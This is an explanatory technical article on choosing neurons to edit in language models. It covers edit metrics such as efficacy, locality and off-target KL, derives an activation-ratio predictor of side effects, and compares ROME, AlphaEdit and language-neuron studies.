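# Which interpretability signals predict good sites for editing neurons in language models

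## What it means to edit a neuron and how an edit is judged

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or part of one) comes next. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Model editing changes a small part of these weights afterwards, for example to correct a wrong fact or remove a memorised email address, without training the model again. Neuron editing, the narrowest form, changes only the weights of one or a few chosen neurons.

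A mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so an editor needs a way to choose which ones to change. Interpretability research, the study of what the internal parts of a model compute, offers many candidate signals, such as the words a neuron appears to promote, how often it fires, and how much it contributes to a given answer. It isn't obvious that any of these signals identifies good places to edit. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) found that in a small model built to be readable, a neuron's firing pattern predicted how few side effects an edit would have, while more readable output predicted more side effects.

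### The two sides of a neuron

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that work on a running vector at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which handles each position separately and contains the neurons. In its older form the feed-forward part computes

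FFN(x) = W_out · act(W_in x)

where x is the residual stream at one position, after rescaling. Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron. Multiplying that row by x gives a single number, and the function act, which flattens most negative values to about zero, turns it into the neuron's activation. The same neuron also has a column in W_out, its write vector. The layer's output is the sum of all the write vectors w, each multiplied by its activation a:

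FFN(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

A neuron's input side determines where it fires and how strongly, and its output side determines what it adds to the residual stream when it fires. The two sides can involve different concepts. For example, a neuron could fire on "Ireland" and write a direction that makes "Dublin" more likely (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

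Most current models use a gated version of the layer. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several, and one of them, SwiGLU, became the usual choice: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have it, and *Prox* (2026) adds Mistral. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU for a smooth function that is close to zero for most negative inputs, it reads

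FFN(x) = W_out · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

Each neuron now has two input vectors and one write vector. Gerstner and Schütze point out that the second factor can be negative, so the activation can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its write vector from the stream. An edited write vector that promotes "Rome" when the activation is positive will therefore suppress "Rome" when the activation is negative.

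### What an editor can change

The commonest edit adds a vector v, scaled by a strength β, to the write vector of a neuron u:

w_u ← w_u + βv

At a position where the neuron's activation is a, the layer's output changes by aβv. Oskin uses this edit, with the embedding of the token he wants to promote as v. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead learn a separate vector for each chosen neuron. They train these vectors to raise the probability of the new answer, with penalties for changing predictions inside the prompt and for repeating the new answer. ROME, the best-known method for editing facts, also edits W_out, but it changes the matrix as a whole instead of selecting neurons.

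An editor can also change a neuron's write vector. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) does this to make a model forget memorised email addresses and similar data. It multiplies the write vector by the unembedding to score every token, lowers the score of the token to forget, and maps the altered scores back into a vector that replaces the old one. It repeats this process until the token ranks low enough.

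Setting the write vector to zero removes the neuron's contribution everywhere, so it is more a test than a repair. A small effect in this test doesn't show that the neuron is unused, because other neurons can duplicate the computation it takes part in. When Oskin zeroed single neurons of one type in his model, the prediction error hardly changed, but zeroing all the neurons of that type raised it by 0.65 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

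Changing a neuron's input weights alters when it fires but not what it writes. Each neuron Oskin edited has two sets of input weights and multiplies their results. He fitted one set to contexts containing "king" and the other to contexts containing "France". The edited neuron then reached an activation of 0.35 when both words were present and exactly 0 otherwise.

All of these are permanent changes to weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters activations while the model runs. The usual method, described in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), is to find a direction that represents a concept, often by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set, and add it to the activations at chosen layers during generation. This vector is the same for every text, whereas an edited neuron's contribution grows and shrinks with its activation.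 That is why, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes, a constant steering vector cannot be folded into a weight matrix. The distinction between steering and weight editing is not sharp, though, because removing a direction from a layer's output is a linear operation that an editor can write permanently into W_out. *Steer2Edit* (2026) also uses steering directions to edit individual weight components. Evidence from steering is relevant to neuron editing, but it cannot replace evidence from the edits themselves.

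### Whether the edit works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) supplied the field's standard measures for judging edits. The standard example comes from the paper's project page, where the team edits GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Efficacy is how far the edit produces the intended change on the intended input, here a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Researchers score it in ways that differ in strictness. Meng and colleagues count a success when "Rome" becomes more probable than "Paris". Pan and colleagues require the new answer to be the most probable of all. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use a graded score, the gain in probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

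(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If "Rome" rises from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.5.

Generality means that the edit holds under paraphrase. The edited GPT-J passes some demanding versions of this test. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, it continues as though the tower were in Rome. However, *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the same method, found that the change appears only when the prompt contains the tower's name. Given a prompt about Paris, the model still places the tower there. The usual paraphrase tests cannot detect this because they reword the question but keep the subject's name.

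### Whether it leaves everything else alone

Locality is how little the model's outputs change on inputs the edit was not meant to affect. Specificity is narrower and concerns whether similar but distinct items keep their correct answers. For an edit about the Eiffel Tower, these items could be other Paris landmarks, such as the Louvre. Meng and colleagues test specificity by counting how often the old answer stays more probable than the new one for these items.

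Neighbours of this kind keep the relation and change the subject, while others do the reverse, such as the tower's height or its designer. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of the musician Prince, whose mother should stay the same after an edit to his sibling. Pan and colleagues found ROME weak on neighbours that share the edited subject. On GPT-J, 99.2% of its edits succeeded, but it scored 37.4% on a locality test made up almost entirely of such neighbours. Some neighbouring facts ought to change, so the editor has to decide which ones before locality can be judged. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), changing the US president should also change the First Lady, but not the capital or the currency. Likewise, moving the tower to Rome should also put it in Italy, but leave its height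 the same.

The choice of test prompts can hide damage. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on each new fact, then asked the model about an unrelated fact drawn from a large pool. Accuracy was 23.2%, against 24.2% for the untouched model, so the edit looked harmless. But when they tested neighbouring subjects in a harder set of edits they had built, the share of cases where the model preferred the correct answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Fine-tuning GPT-J the same way reached 100% efficacy, but the model preferred the correct answer in only 10.3% of the neighbouring cases.

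Off-target KL avoids the need for a list of questions with known answers. It compares the whole next-token distribution before the edit, P, with the one after it, P′:

KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / P′(t) )

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when nothing has changed. The editor averages it over text where the edit should have no effect. Oskin uses the positions where the edited neuron does not fire, and this choice greatly affects the comparison between models. Edits in his model and in a conventional one scored similarly over all positions (0.019 and 0.026), but their scores differed by a factor of 50 or more over non-firing positions in the deeper half of the network.

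The average KL can also be low even when the edited model gets particular facts wrong. If an edit shifts one prompt in a thousand by 3 nats and leaves the others unchanged, the average KL is only 0.003, but the shifted prompt may be the question about the Louvre. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes between requiring the average KL to stay under a tolerance and requiring the KL on every prompt to do so.

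Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, show the problem in real edits. After they moved the Louvre to Rome in a GPT-2 model, a mention of the Louvre was enough to make it complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They then built a benchmark that places the edited statement in front of each neighbour question. ROME on GPT-J had looked almost harmless on the plain questions, with 79% right against 83% for the unedited model. With the statement in front it got 33% right against 63%. (The unedited model drops as well, so the prompt format explains part of the fall.)

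Average KL and the share of neighbouring facts kept correct did not always agree, even on the same prompts. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the edit over several layers, did slightly better than constrained fine-tuning on average KL (9.0 × 10⁻⁶ against 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, where lower is better) but kept fewer neighbouring facts correct (32% against 38%).

The absolute size of those KL figures should be read with caution. The reported average for ROME on GPT-J is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is too small for an edit that moved the average gap in probability between the correct answer and the edited one from +0.11 to −0.12. The computation probably averaged over the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries instead of summing over them as the formula requires, which would put the true value near 0.9 nats. A constant factor doesn't affect the comparison between methods, but it means these numbers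 can't be compared with Oskin's.

### Comparing sites at matched efficacy

An editor can make any edit harmless by making it weak enough. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a steering experiment in which KL was 0.019 at strength 10, 0.076 at strength 20 and 0.303 at strength 40. Each doubling of the strength multiplied this side effect by about four, as expected for small changes. If someone edited one neuron at strength 10 and another at strength 20, the first could appear to have a quarter of the side effect only because its edit was weaker.

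Matched efficacy removes this artefact by adjusting β separately for each site until all sites reach the same intended effect, 2.0 nats in Oskin's case, before comparing side effects. Using the same β for every neuron would not match the effects, because activations differ in size. Oskin's neurons, unlike conventional ones, cannot exceed 1. Using vectors of equal length would not match them either. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that a random direction does less damage downstream than a meaningful one of the same length, and therefore calibrates its random controls by their effect on the output.

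There are other ways to put edits on one scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fixes a KL budget and compares how much effect each direction achieves within it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) divides KL by the size of the effect. If the effect grows in proportion to strength while KL grows with its square, this ratio still favors weak edits. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* divides the effect by the square root of KL, which largely removes that bias.

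Matching every site at 2.0 nats removes all information from the comparison about which sites were easy to change, and it excludes neurons that cannot reach the target. In three of the twelve layers of Oskin's model, none of the neurons whose activation cannot exceed 1 fired enough to edit.

### Reading a rank correlation

Oskin's evidence about signals consists of rank correlations, which compare the order of the neurons when ranked by the signal with their order when ranked by the side effect. A value of +1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ranks suit this purpose because off-target KL varies over several orders of magnitude, so a few extreme neurons would dominate an ordinary correlation.

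| Signal | Meaning | Rank correlation with off-target KL |
|---|---|---|
| Crispness | share of positions where the neuron is nearly fully off or fully on | −0.56 |
| Firing density | share of positions where it is active | +0.43 |
| Decodability | whether its write vector translates into a recognisable group of tokens | +0.48 |

Crisper neurons thus tended to leak less, and neurons with readable outputs tended to leak more. The link between crispness and leakage is real but loose. With a correlation of −0.56, the crisper of two randomly chosen neurons would leak less about seven times in ten, if both measures followed bell curves after rescaling. The correlation doesn't establish that crispness reduces leakage. The leakiest neurons in Oskin's sample are mostly in the first layer and the crisp ones are deep in the network, so depth could produce part of the correlation. The result also comes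 from only one model, trained once.

A useful check on a signal is how much it adds to a simpler predictor. Hase and colleagues tested whether a causal measure of where a model stores a fact predicts the success of an edit. At one layer of GPT-J, the correlation over 652 facts was −0.13, which is statistically significant but almost useless for prediction. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the causal measure raised this to 94.8%.

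### Three questions for a signal

An editor working on the Eiffel Tower's location might want to know which neurons carry the answer "Paris", which could make the model answer "Rome", and which could do so without changing its answer for the Louvre. A signal may help identify one of these groups and be useless for the others. Many neurons may carry "Paris" redundantly, so that changing only one has no effect. A neuron with no part in the original behaviour may still serve as an edit site. Oskin freely chose the neuron for his "king" and "France" edit, and Hase and colleagues stress that a successful edit does not show that its site was necessary or the best available. A neuron that both carries "Paris" and responds well to editing may fire just as strongly on the Louvre, in which case the edit would also make the model place the Louvre in Rome.

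## Why a neuron's firing pattern limits the side effects of an edit

An edit to a neuron's write vector affects the model's output only through the neuron's activation, so its side effects depend on how active the neuron is on other text compared with the target. The steps below derive a formula for this from standard approximations. Readers can check the derivation by hand, but it is not a published result, and its last step needs an assumption that real models meet only roughly.

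### From activation to side effect

Adding a vector Δ to the write vector of neuron u changes the layer's output at a position with input x by

a_u(x)Δ

where a_u(x) is the neuron's activation there, so a silent neuron changes nothing. The expression is exact, because the edit leaves the input weights, and with them the activation, as they were.

Later layers turn this change into a shift δ in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For a small edit the shift is proportional to its cause:

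δ ≈ a_u(x) · JΔ

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each logit per unit of change in the layer's output.

The next step turns the logit shift into a KL divergence. Let z be the logits before the edit, p the probabilities they produce, and L(z) the logarithm of the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all tokens. Substituting the definition of p into the formula for KL gives, exactly,

KL = L(z + δ) − L(z) − pᵀδ

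The slope of L is p, so in a series expansion the first-order term cancels pᵀδ. The second derivative of L is F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

*JuDi* (2026) gives the full proof. The expression δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit shifts when tokens are drawn with probabilities p. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore gives a predicted KL of zero, which is correct because the probabilities stay the same. For two equally likely tokens, raising one logit by 0.2 gives a predicted KL of 0.0050, compared with an exact value of 0.00499.

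Putting the steps together, the KL at a position is about

½ a_u(x)² · ΔᵀGΔ, with G = JᵀFJ

The matrix G measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to changes in each direction at that layer. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent expression for steering vectors. The second-order formula needs only the first-order matrix J because the network's own curvature is multiplied by the slope of the KL, which is zero at the unedited model (*Jacobian Scopes*, 2026).

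Experiments directly support this part of the derivation. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, added 64 random directions, at 14 strengths, to the activations of four models with seven to nine billion weights. The KL predicted from G closely tracked the KL they observed.

The last step brings in matched efficacy. The effect on the target is roughly proportional to a_u(target) times the size of Δ, so a neuron that responds half as strongly to the target needs an edit twice as large. Once every edit reaches the same effect, the size of Δ is proportional to 1/a_u(target), and

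predicted side effect ∝ (mean of a_u(x)² over off-target positions) / a_u(target)²

This holds if the same change in a layer's output has the same downstream effect whichever neuron produced it and wherever it occurs. The sign of the activation doesn't matter, so in a gated layer a strongly negative activation on unrelated text is as harmful as an equally strong positive one.

For a neuron that is always either silent or at its target level, the ratio equals its firing density outside the target. Crispness is a rougher proxy for the ratio. Oskin counts an activation as crisp when it lies within 0.1 of fully off or fully on. Suppose two neurons both reach 1 on the target, but on all other text one stays at 0.1 and the other at 0.001. Both are perfectly crisp, but their predicted side effects differ by a factor of 10,000. A neuron that is fully on at every position is also perfectly crisp,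 yet an edit to it would apply at full strength everywhere. The correlations Oskin measured have the signs this ratio predicts, but the ratio itself should be the better signal. An editor can compute it by running the unedited model on the target prompt and a sample of ordinary text.

### Four neurons compared

Suppose someone wants to edit a model so that it says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and has three candidate neurons to edit. The figures are invented. "Elsewhere" is the neuron's root mean square activation on other text, which is the square root of the mean in the formula above.

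| Neuron | Activation on target | Activation elsewhere | Ratio | Predicted KL relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 2,500 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 100 |

B responds to the target as strongly as A but is 50 times as active on other text, and squaring that ratio gives the factor of 2,500. C is as inactive as A on other text, so an editor who looked only at firing density might rate the two equally. But C barely responds to the tower, so its edit must be ten times as large, and its faint activity on other text then causes 100 times as much damage as A's.

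A fourth neuron, D, fires at 2.0 on every French landmark and on nothing else. If French landmarks other than the tower take up one position in 100,000, D's ratio is 0.00001 and its predicted average KL is 0.4 times that of A. By this measure, D is the best site of the four. But D's activation is the same on the Louvre as on the Eiffel Tower, so the edit applies to the Louvre at full strength and probably makes the model place it in Rome too.

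Oskin's off-target KL would miss this problem because it excludes positions where D fires, and D fires on the Louvre. Computing the ratio separately for the items that must stay correct would reveal it. For D on the Louvre, the ratio is 2.0² / 2.0² = 1, which is a clear warning of side effects.

### The same principle across a whole layer

ROME applies this principle to all the neurons of a layer at once. Their activations at one position form a vector k = (a₁, …, aₙ), known as a key, and multiplying W_out by the key gives the layer's output. Meng and colleagues, who picked the layer with the help of causal tracing, a test of which internal states can restore a correct answer, obtain the target key k* by running the subject's name after 50 short random prefixes and averaging the keys at its last token. They then search for an output vector v* that makes the model give the new answer, with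 a penalty for changing how it continues "The Eiffel Tower is a". The edit is

Ŵ = W + Λ(M⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((M⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W stands for W_out. M, which the original paper calls C, is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text. Its diagonal entries are each neuron's mean squared activation, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much pairs of neurons fire together.

At a position with key k, the edit changes the layer's output by v* − Wk* multiplied by

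((M⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((M⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

At the target, this fraction is 1, so the layer outputs exactly v*. On other inputs, it scales the edit's effect, as a_u(x)/a_u(target) does for a single neuron.

The inverse of M steers the edit away from activity patterns that are common in ordinary text. Suppose neurons A, B and C made up the whole layer and M were diagonal. Then M⁻¹k* divides each neuron's target activation by that neuron's mean square activation, giving 20,000 for A, 8 for B and 2,000 for C. ROME would change A's write vector ten times as much as C's and 2,500 times as much as B's.

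For a given change at the target, ROME's weighting of the neurons gives the smallest possible mean squared change in the layer's output over the sample. Editing one neuron is the special case where that neuron gets all the weight. So if downstream sensitivity is equal, ROME's predicted average side effect is at most that of the best single neuron in the layer. In the three-neuron example, it is about 1% below neuron A's.

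However, the optimum applies only to the average. Prompts about the tower's height or designer contain the same subject and produce nearly the same key, so the fraction stays close to 1 and almost the whole edit applies. This is probably one reason Pan and colleagues found that ROME scored poorly on neighbours that share the edited subject.

ROME also has a counterpart to neuron C. The denominator (M⁻¹k*)ᵀk* measures how strongly the edit responds to its own target, and a small value forces a large edit. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied single ROME edits that wrecked a model. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for these edits and 9.60 for ordinary ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 69 to about 26,000. This happened because the code inconsistently used the averaged key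 in one place and the key of the bare subject in another. The two keys differ greatly when the subject is the first token of the prompt. When the code used the averaged key throughout, perplexity was 71.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, go further and try to make the change on preserved knowledge exactly zero. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a pattern of activity across the neurons, and its eigenvalue is small when the preserved facts hardly use that pattern. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 form the columns of a matrix Û, and the projector P = ÛÛᵀ removes everything else from the edit:

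Δ_W = RK₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, R is the difference between the desired and current outputs for those facts, and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. If P removed every pattern that the preserved facts use, PK₀ would be zero and the edit would leave the layer's output on those facts unchanged. A neuron that is silent on all the preserved facts is the simplest example of a pattern they don't use.

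In practice the protection is only partial. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, specificity was 67.9% with AlphaEdit, compared with 51.6% with MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained 69.0% in the same setting and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000.

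*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) traces the leakage to the cut-off. The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are usually all above zero, so no pattern is completely unused. Treating the small ones as zero lets each edit disturb the preserved facts slightly, and these disturbances accumulate.

The projection may not be what protects the model. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that at the default cut-off it removes only a few dozen patterns in a layer of Llama 3 8B, and that switching it off barely changed the results across most settings. Most of the protection came from a general penalty on the size of the update. Making the projection remove more patterns improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy.

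The formula accounts for this trade-off. For one new fact with no earlier edits it reduces to

Δ_W = r k*ᵀP / (1 + k*ᵀPk*)

where r is the desired change in output. The change actually achieved at the target is r multiplied by k*ᵀPk* / (1 + k*ᵀPk*), which is close to zero if P removes most of k*. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise notes that projection can weaken an edit whose key overlaps heavily used directions. The editor can avoid activity shared with other facts only as far as the target has activity of its own.

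### Where the derivation can fail

The weakest assumption is that the model is equally sensitive to every edit downstream. Shafran and Geva found that a typical prediction is sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, out of several thousand in the residual stream. These directions change with the context. Edits to two neurons with the same ratio can therefore have different side effects if one edit happens to point along a sensitive direction on unrelated text. An edit in an earlier layer also passes through more layers that can amplify it.

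It is uncertain how much unequal sensitivity matters for choosing neurons. Wang and colleagues compared steering directions computed from G with directions computed as if sensitivity were equal everywhere, at the same change in the target concept. Using G lowered off-target KL by median factors of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B. These factors are much smaller than the 2,500 and 100 in the worked example, so unequal sensitivity probably wouldn't erase a large gap between two neurons in the same layer, but it might erase a twofold or threefold gap. The comparison doesn't cover neurons in different layers.

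An editor can also measure how sensitive the loss is to a change instead of assuming it. The slope of the model's loss with respect to a weight in a write vector is the neuron's activation multiplied by the slope with respect to the layer's output. The average of this slope squared, called the Fisher value, therefore combines firing and sensitivity. *FisherEdit* penalises changes to weights with high Fisher values. On three models, its specificity was 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's, with nearly the same efficacy. *CrispEdit* (2026) multiplies a measure of how heavily the layer uses an input pattern by a measure of how sensitive the loss is to an output direction, and allows changes only where the product is small. This permits some edits that AlphaEdit rules out, since a change that hardly affects the loss can be harmless even where the neurons fire.

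The KL approximation is reliable only for small shifts. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that it can err in either direction. Raising one of two equally likely tokens by 4 logits gives a predicted KL of 2.0, while the exact value is 1.3. Raising a token with a probability of 0.01 by 6 logits gives a predicted KL of 0.18, while the exact value is 1.55. The underestimate is more worrying for an editor because the promoted answer is usually improbable on unrelated text, so a strong leak would do far more damage there than the formula predicts.

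An edit can also change the prediction at a position where the edited neuron doesn't fire, because attention carries information from earlier positions where it did. This may be why the GPT-2 model edited by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues placed Obama's birth in Rome after a mention of the Louvre. The edit could have acted at the word "Louvre" and affected a prediction several tokens later.

Edits to input weights need a different calculation. If the activation changes from a_u(x) to a′_u(x), the layer's output changes by

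(a′_u(x) − a_u(x)) w_u

and the old firing pattern alone no longer limits the damage. A neuron that was silent almost everywhere can start to fire on unrelated text. To predict the side effects, the editor has to run the neuron with its new input weights and measure where its activation has changed.

Finally, one concept may be spread over many neurons. Changing the model's existing behavior then requires editing the whole group, which changes the layer's output by the sum of a_u(x)Δ_u over those neurons. If m neurons respond alike to the target but their stray activity falls on different positions, dividing an edit equally among them reduces the predicted KL to 1/m of that for one such neuron. There is no reduction if their stray activity coincides. In Oskin's main model, moving a concept required editing a median of 562 neurons that fired together, and off-target KL rose from 0.002 to 0.014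 as the edits grew stronger. In a version trained with a penalty on neurons firing together, editing one neuron was enough, and off-target KL stayed near 0.0001 at every strength.

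## Firing selectivity as a guide in ordinary language models

The activation ratio derived above assumes a narrow target, such as the name of the Eiffel Tower. Researchers who use firing statistics on ordinary language models usually have broader aims, such as changing the language of the output or making it less toxic. They run the model over a labelled corpus, record how each neuron responds, and select those that respond mostly to one class of text. Editing neurons chosen this way has generally worked better than editing random ones. It is less clear whether editing a more selective neuron has more local effects.

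### Three scores for selectivity

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still uses. For each language k, p_k is the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of the result:

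p′_k = p_k / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

LAPE = −Σ p′_k log p′_k

A low score means that the neuron's firing is concentrated in one or two languages. Three invented neurons show how it behaves.

| Neuron | French | German | Hindi | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| G | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.37 |

E and G get the same score although G hardly ever fires. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for an activity threshold. Tang and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities and select neurons with LAPE scores in the lowest 1%. The threshold was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, so a "French neuron" has to fire on more than half of all French tokens. Such a neuron may suit an edit meant for French as a whole, but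 it would be a poor site for editing a single fact because the change would affect most French text.

The score also depends on which languages are in the corpus, as Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. If neuron E also fires on 60% of Spanish tokens, adding Spanish raises its LAPE from 0.37 to 0.88. The neuron might still count as language-specific, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that the method accepts neurons shared by several languages if their scores are low enough.

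Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treat each neuron as a toxicity detector. They take its highest response in each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences and compute the AUROC, the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher response than a random non-toxic one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if the responses are 3 and 1 on two toxic sentences and 2 and 0 on two non-toxic ones, the toxic sentence gets the higher response in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. They count neurons that score above 0.5 as toxicity "experts".

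A simpler score is the difference in mean activation between two conditions. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), whose method is called Neural FOXP2, divide this difference by the spread within each condition:

(mean on target − mean on English) / (s.d. on target + s.d. on English)

All three scores can be poor guides to an edit's side effects. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1.1 throughout toxic text and 1.0 everywhere else. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but the activation ratio is 1.0²/1.1², or 0.83, so an edit would act almost as strongly on harmless text. The difference in means has a similar problem because it is the same for a rise from 0 to 1 as for a rise from 9 to 10. LAPE does not measure the size of the activation at all.

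### Run-time changes and their equivalents in the weights

Most of these experiments alter activations while the model runs, but some of the changes are equivalent to weight edits. In the table, w is the neuron's write vector.

| Change to the activation | Equivalent change to the weights |
|---|---|
| Set to zero everywhere | Set the write vector to zero |
| Multiply by a constant | Multiply the write vector by that constant |
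| Add a constant b | Add the fixed vector b·w to the layer's output |
| Overwrite with a constant c | Zero the write vector and add c·w to the layer's output |
| Set to zero only within a certain range | None in the write vector |

Adding a constant acts even where the neuron was silent, so the neuron's firing pattern no longer confines the change.

### Switching language neurons off and on

When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had selected for each language in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, prediction error rose mainly in that language. The effects were less language-specific when they replaced firing probability with mean activation in the entropy formula. For instance, zeroing the neurons selected for Indonesian also harmed the model's Spanish.

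In the 70-billion-weight model the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons, including 6,082 for French, 6,154 for Spanish and 836 for English. GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons zeroed | French | Spanish | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 3.53 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 | 3.01 |
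| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 | 3.14 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 3.64 |

The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62, more than the 1.50 drop in the Spanish score. Scores for Chinese and Vietnamese, which are unrelated to Spanish, fell by 0.79 and 0.56. By this test, the edits were much less local than the prediction errors suggested.

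Switching neurons on has given mixed results. Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English tasks, then tested them in other languages while holding the test language's neurons at fixed activation values. On XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, setting Llama's LAPE neurons to their mean activation changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. On XQuAD, where the model answers questions from a passage, the same change cut the share of exactly correct answers in Chinese from 56% to 10%. Setting these neurons to zero cut that share from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. Mondal and colleagues report that zeroing the neurons does little harm to task performance. This fits their XNLI results but not these XQuAD results.

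In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) worked with 21 languages and added each neuron's mean activation in the desired language to its current activation instead of overwriting it. In Llama 3.1 8B, their largest selection contained 1,786 neurons for French, 5,687 for Tibetan and 151 for English. They asked six simple questions in one language and tried to force an answer in another. Activating the target language's neurons and switching off those of the source language succeeded in 55.4% of cases, compared with 42.8% when they overwrote the activations. The additions mostly helped or made no difference on translation and question answering, but had mixed results on reading comprehension and XNLI.

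Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the contrast with Mondal and colleagues partly to addition, which preserves token-to-token variation in a neuron's activation. This is plausible, but they also tested more languages and did no task training, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the cause. The forcing results also provide little evidence about locality. Activating Romance or Germanic neurons often improved other languages of the same family, which is useful for translation but means the change wasn't confined to one language. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't closely examined the fluency of the forced answers.

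Selectivity can also miss important neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move the model's internal states between the regions used for different languages. Many of them are not specific to any language, so a search based on LAPE would miss them.

Neural FOXP2 adds a causal test to the selectivity score. Saha and colleagues use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to represent hidden states with a few active components. They multiply each feature's standardised activation difference by how much slightly increasing the feature raises the probability of target-language tokens. They then shift the highest-scoring features at run time, which steers the model without editing its weights.

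On Llama 3 8B, the full method raised the probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens, measured at the start of an answer, from −0.55 to 0.30. Using the same number of random features raised it by only 0.06. Unwanted movement towards Spanish was 0.03, and task performance fell by 0.01.

Two partial versions of the method are more informative about locality because they had similar effects on the Hindi measure. Shifting only the selected features raised it by 0.54, with leakage of 0.09 into Spanish. Applying the main language directions to all features raised it by 0.48, with leakage of 0.18. Restricting the change to selected features was associated with half the leakage, but the selection combined firing with the causal test, so the reduction can't be attributed to firing alone.

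### Permanent edits to selected neurons

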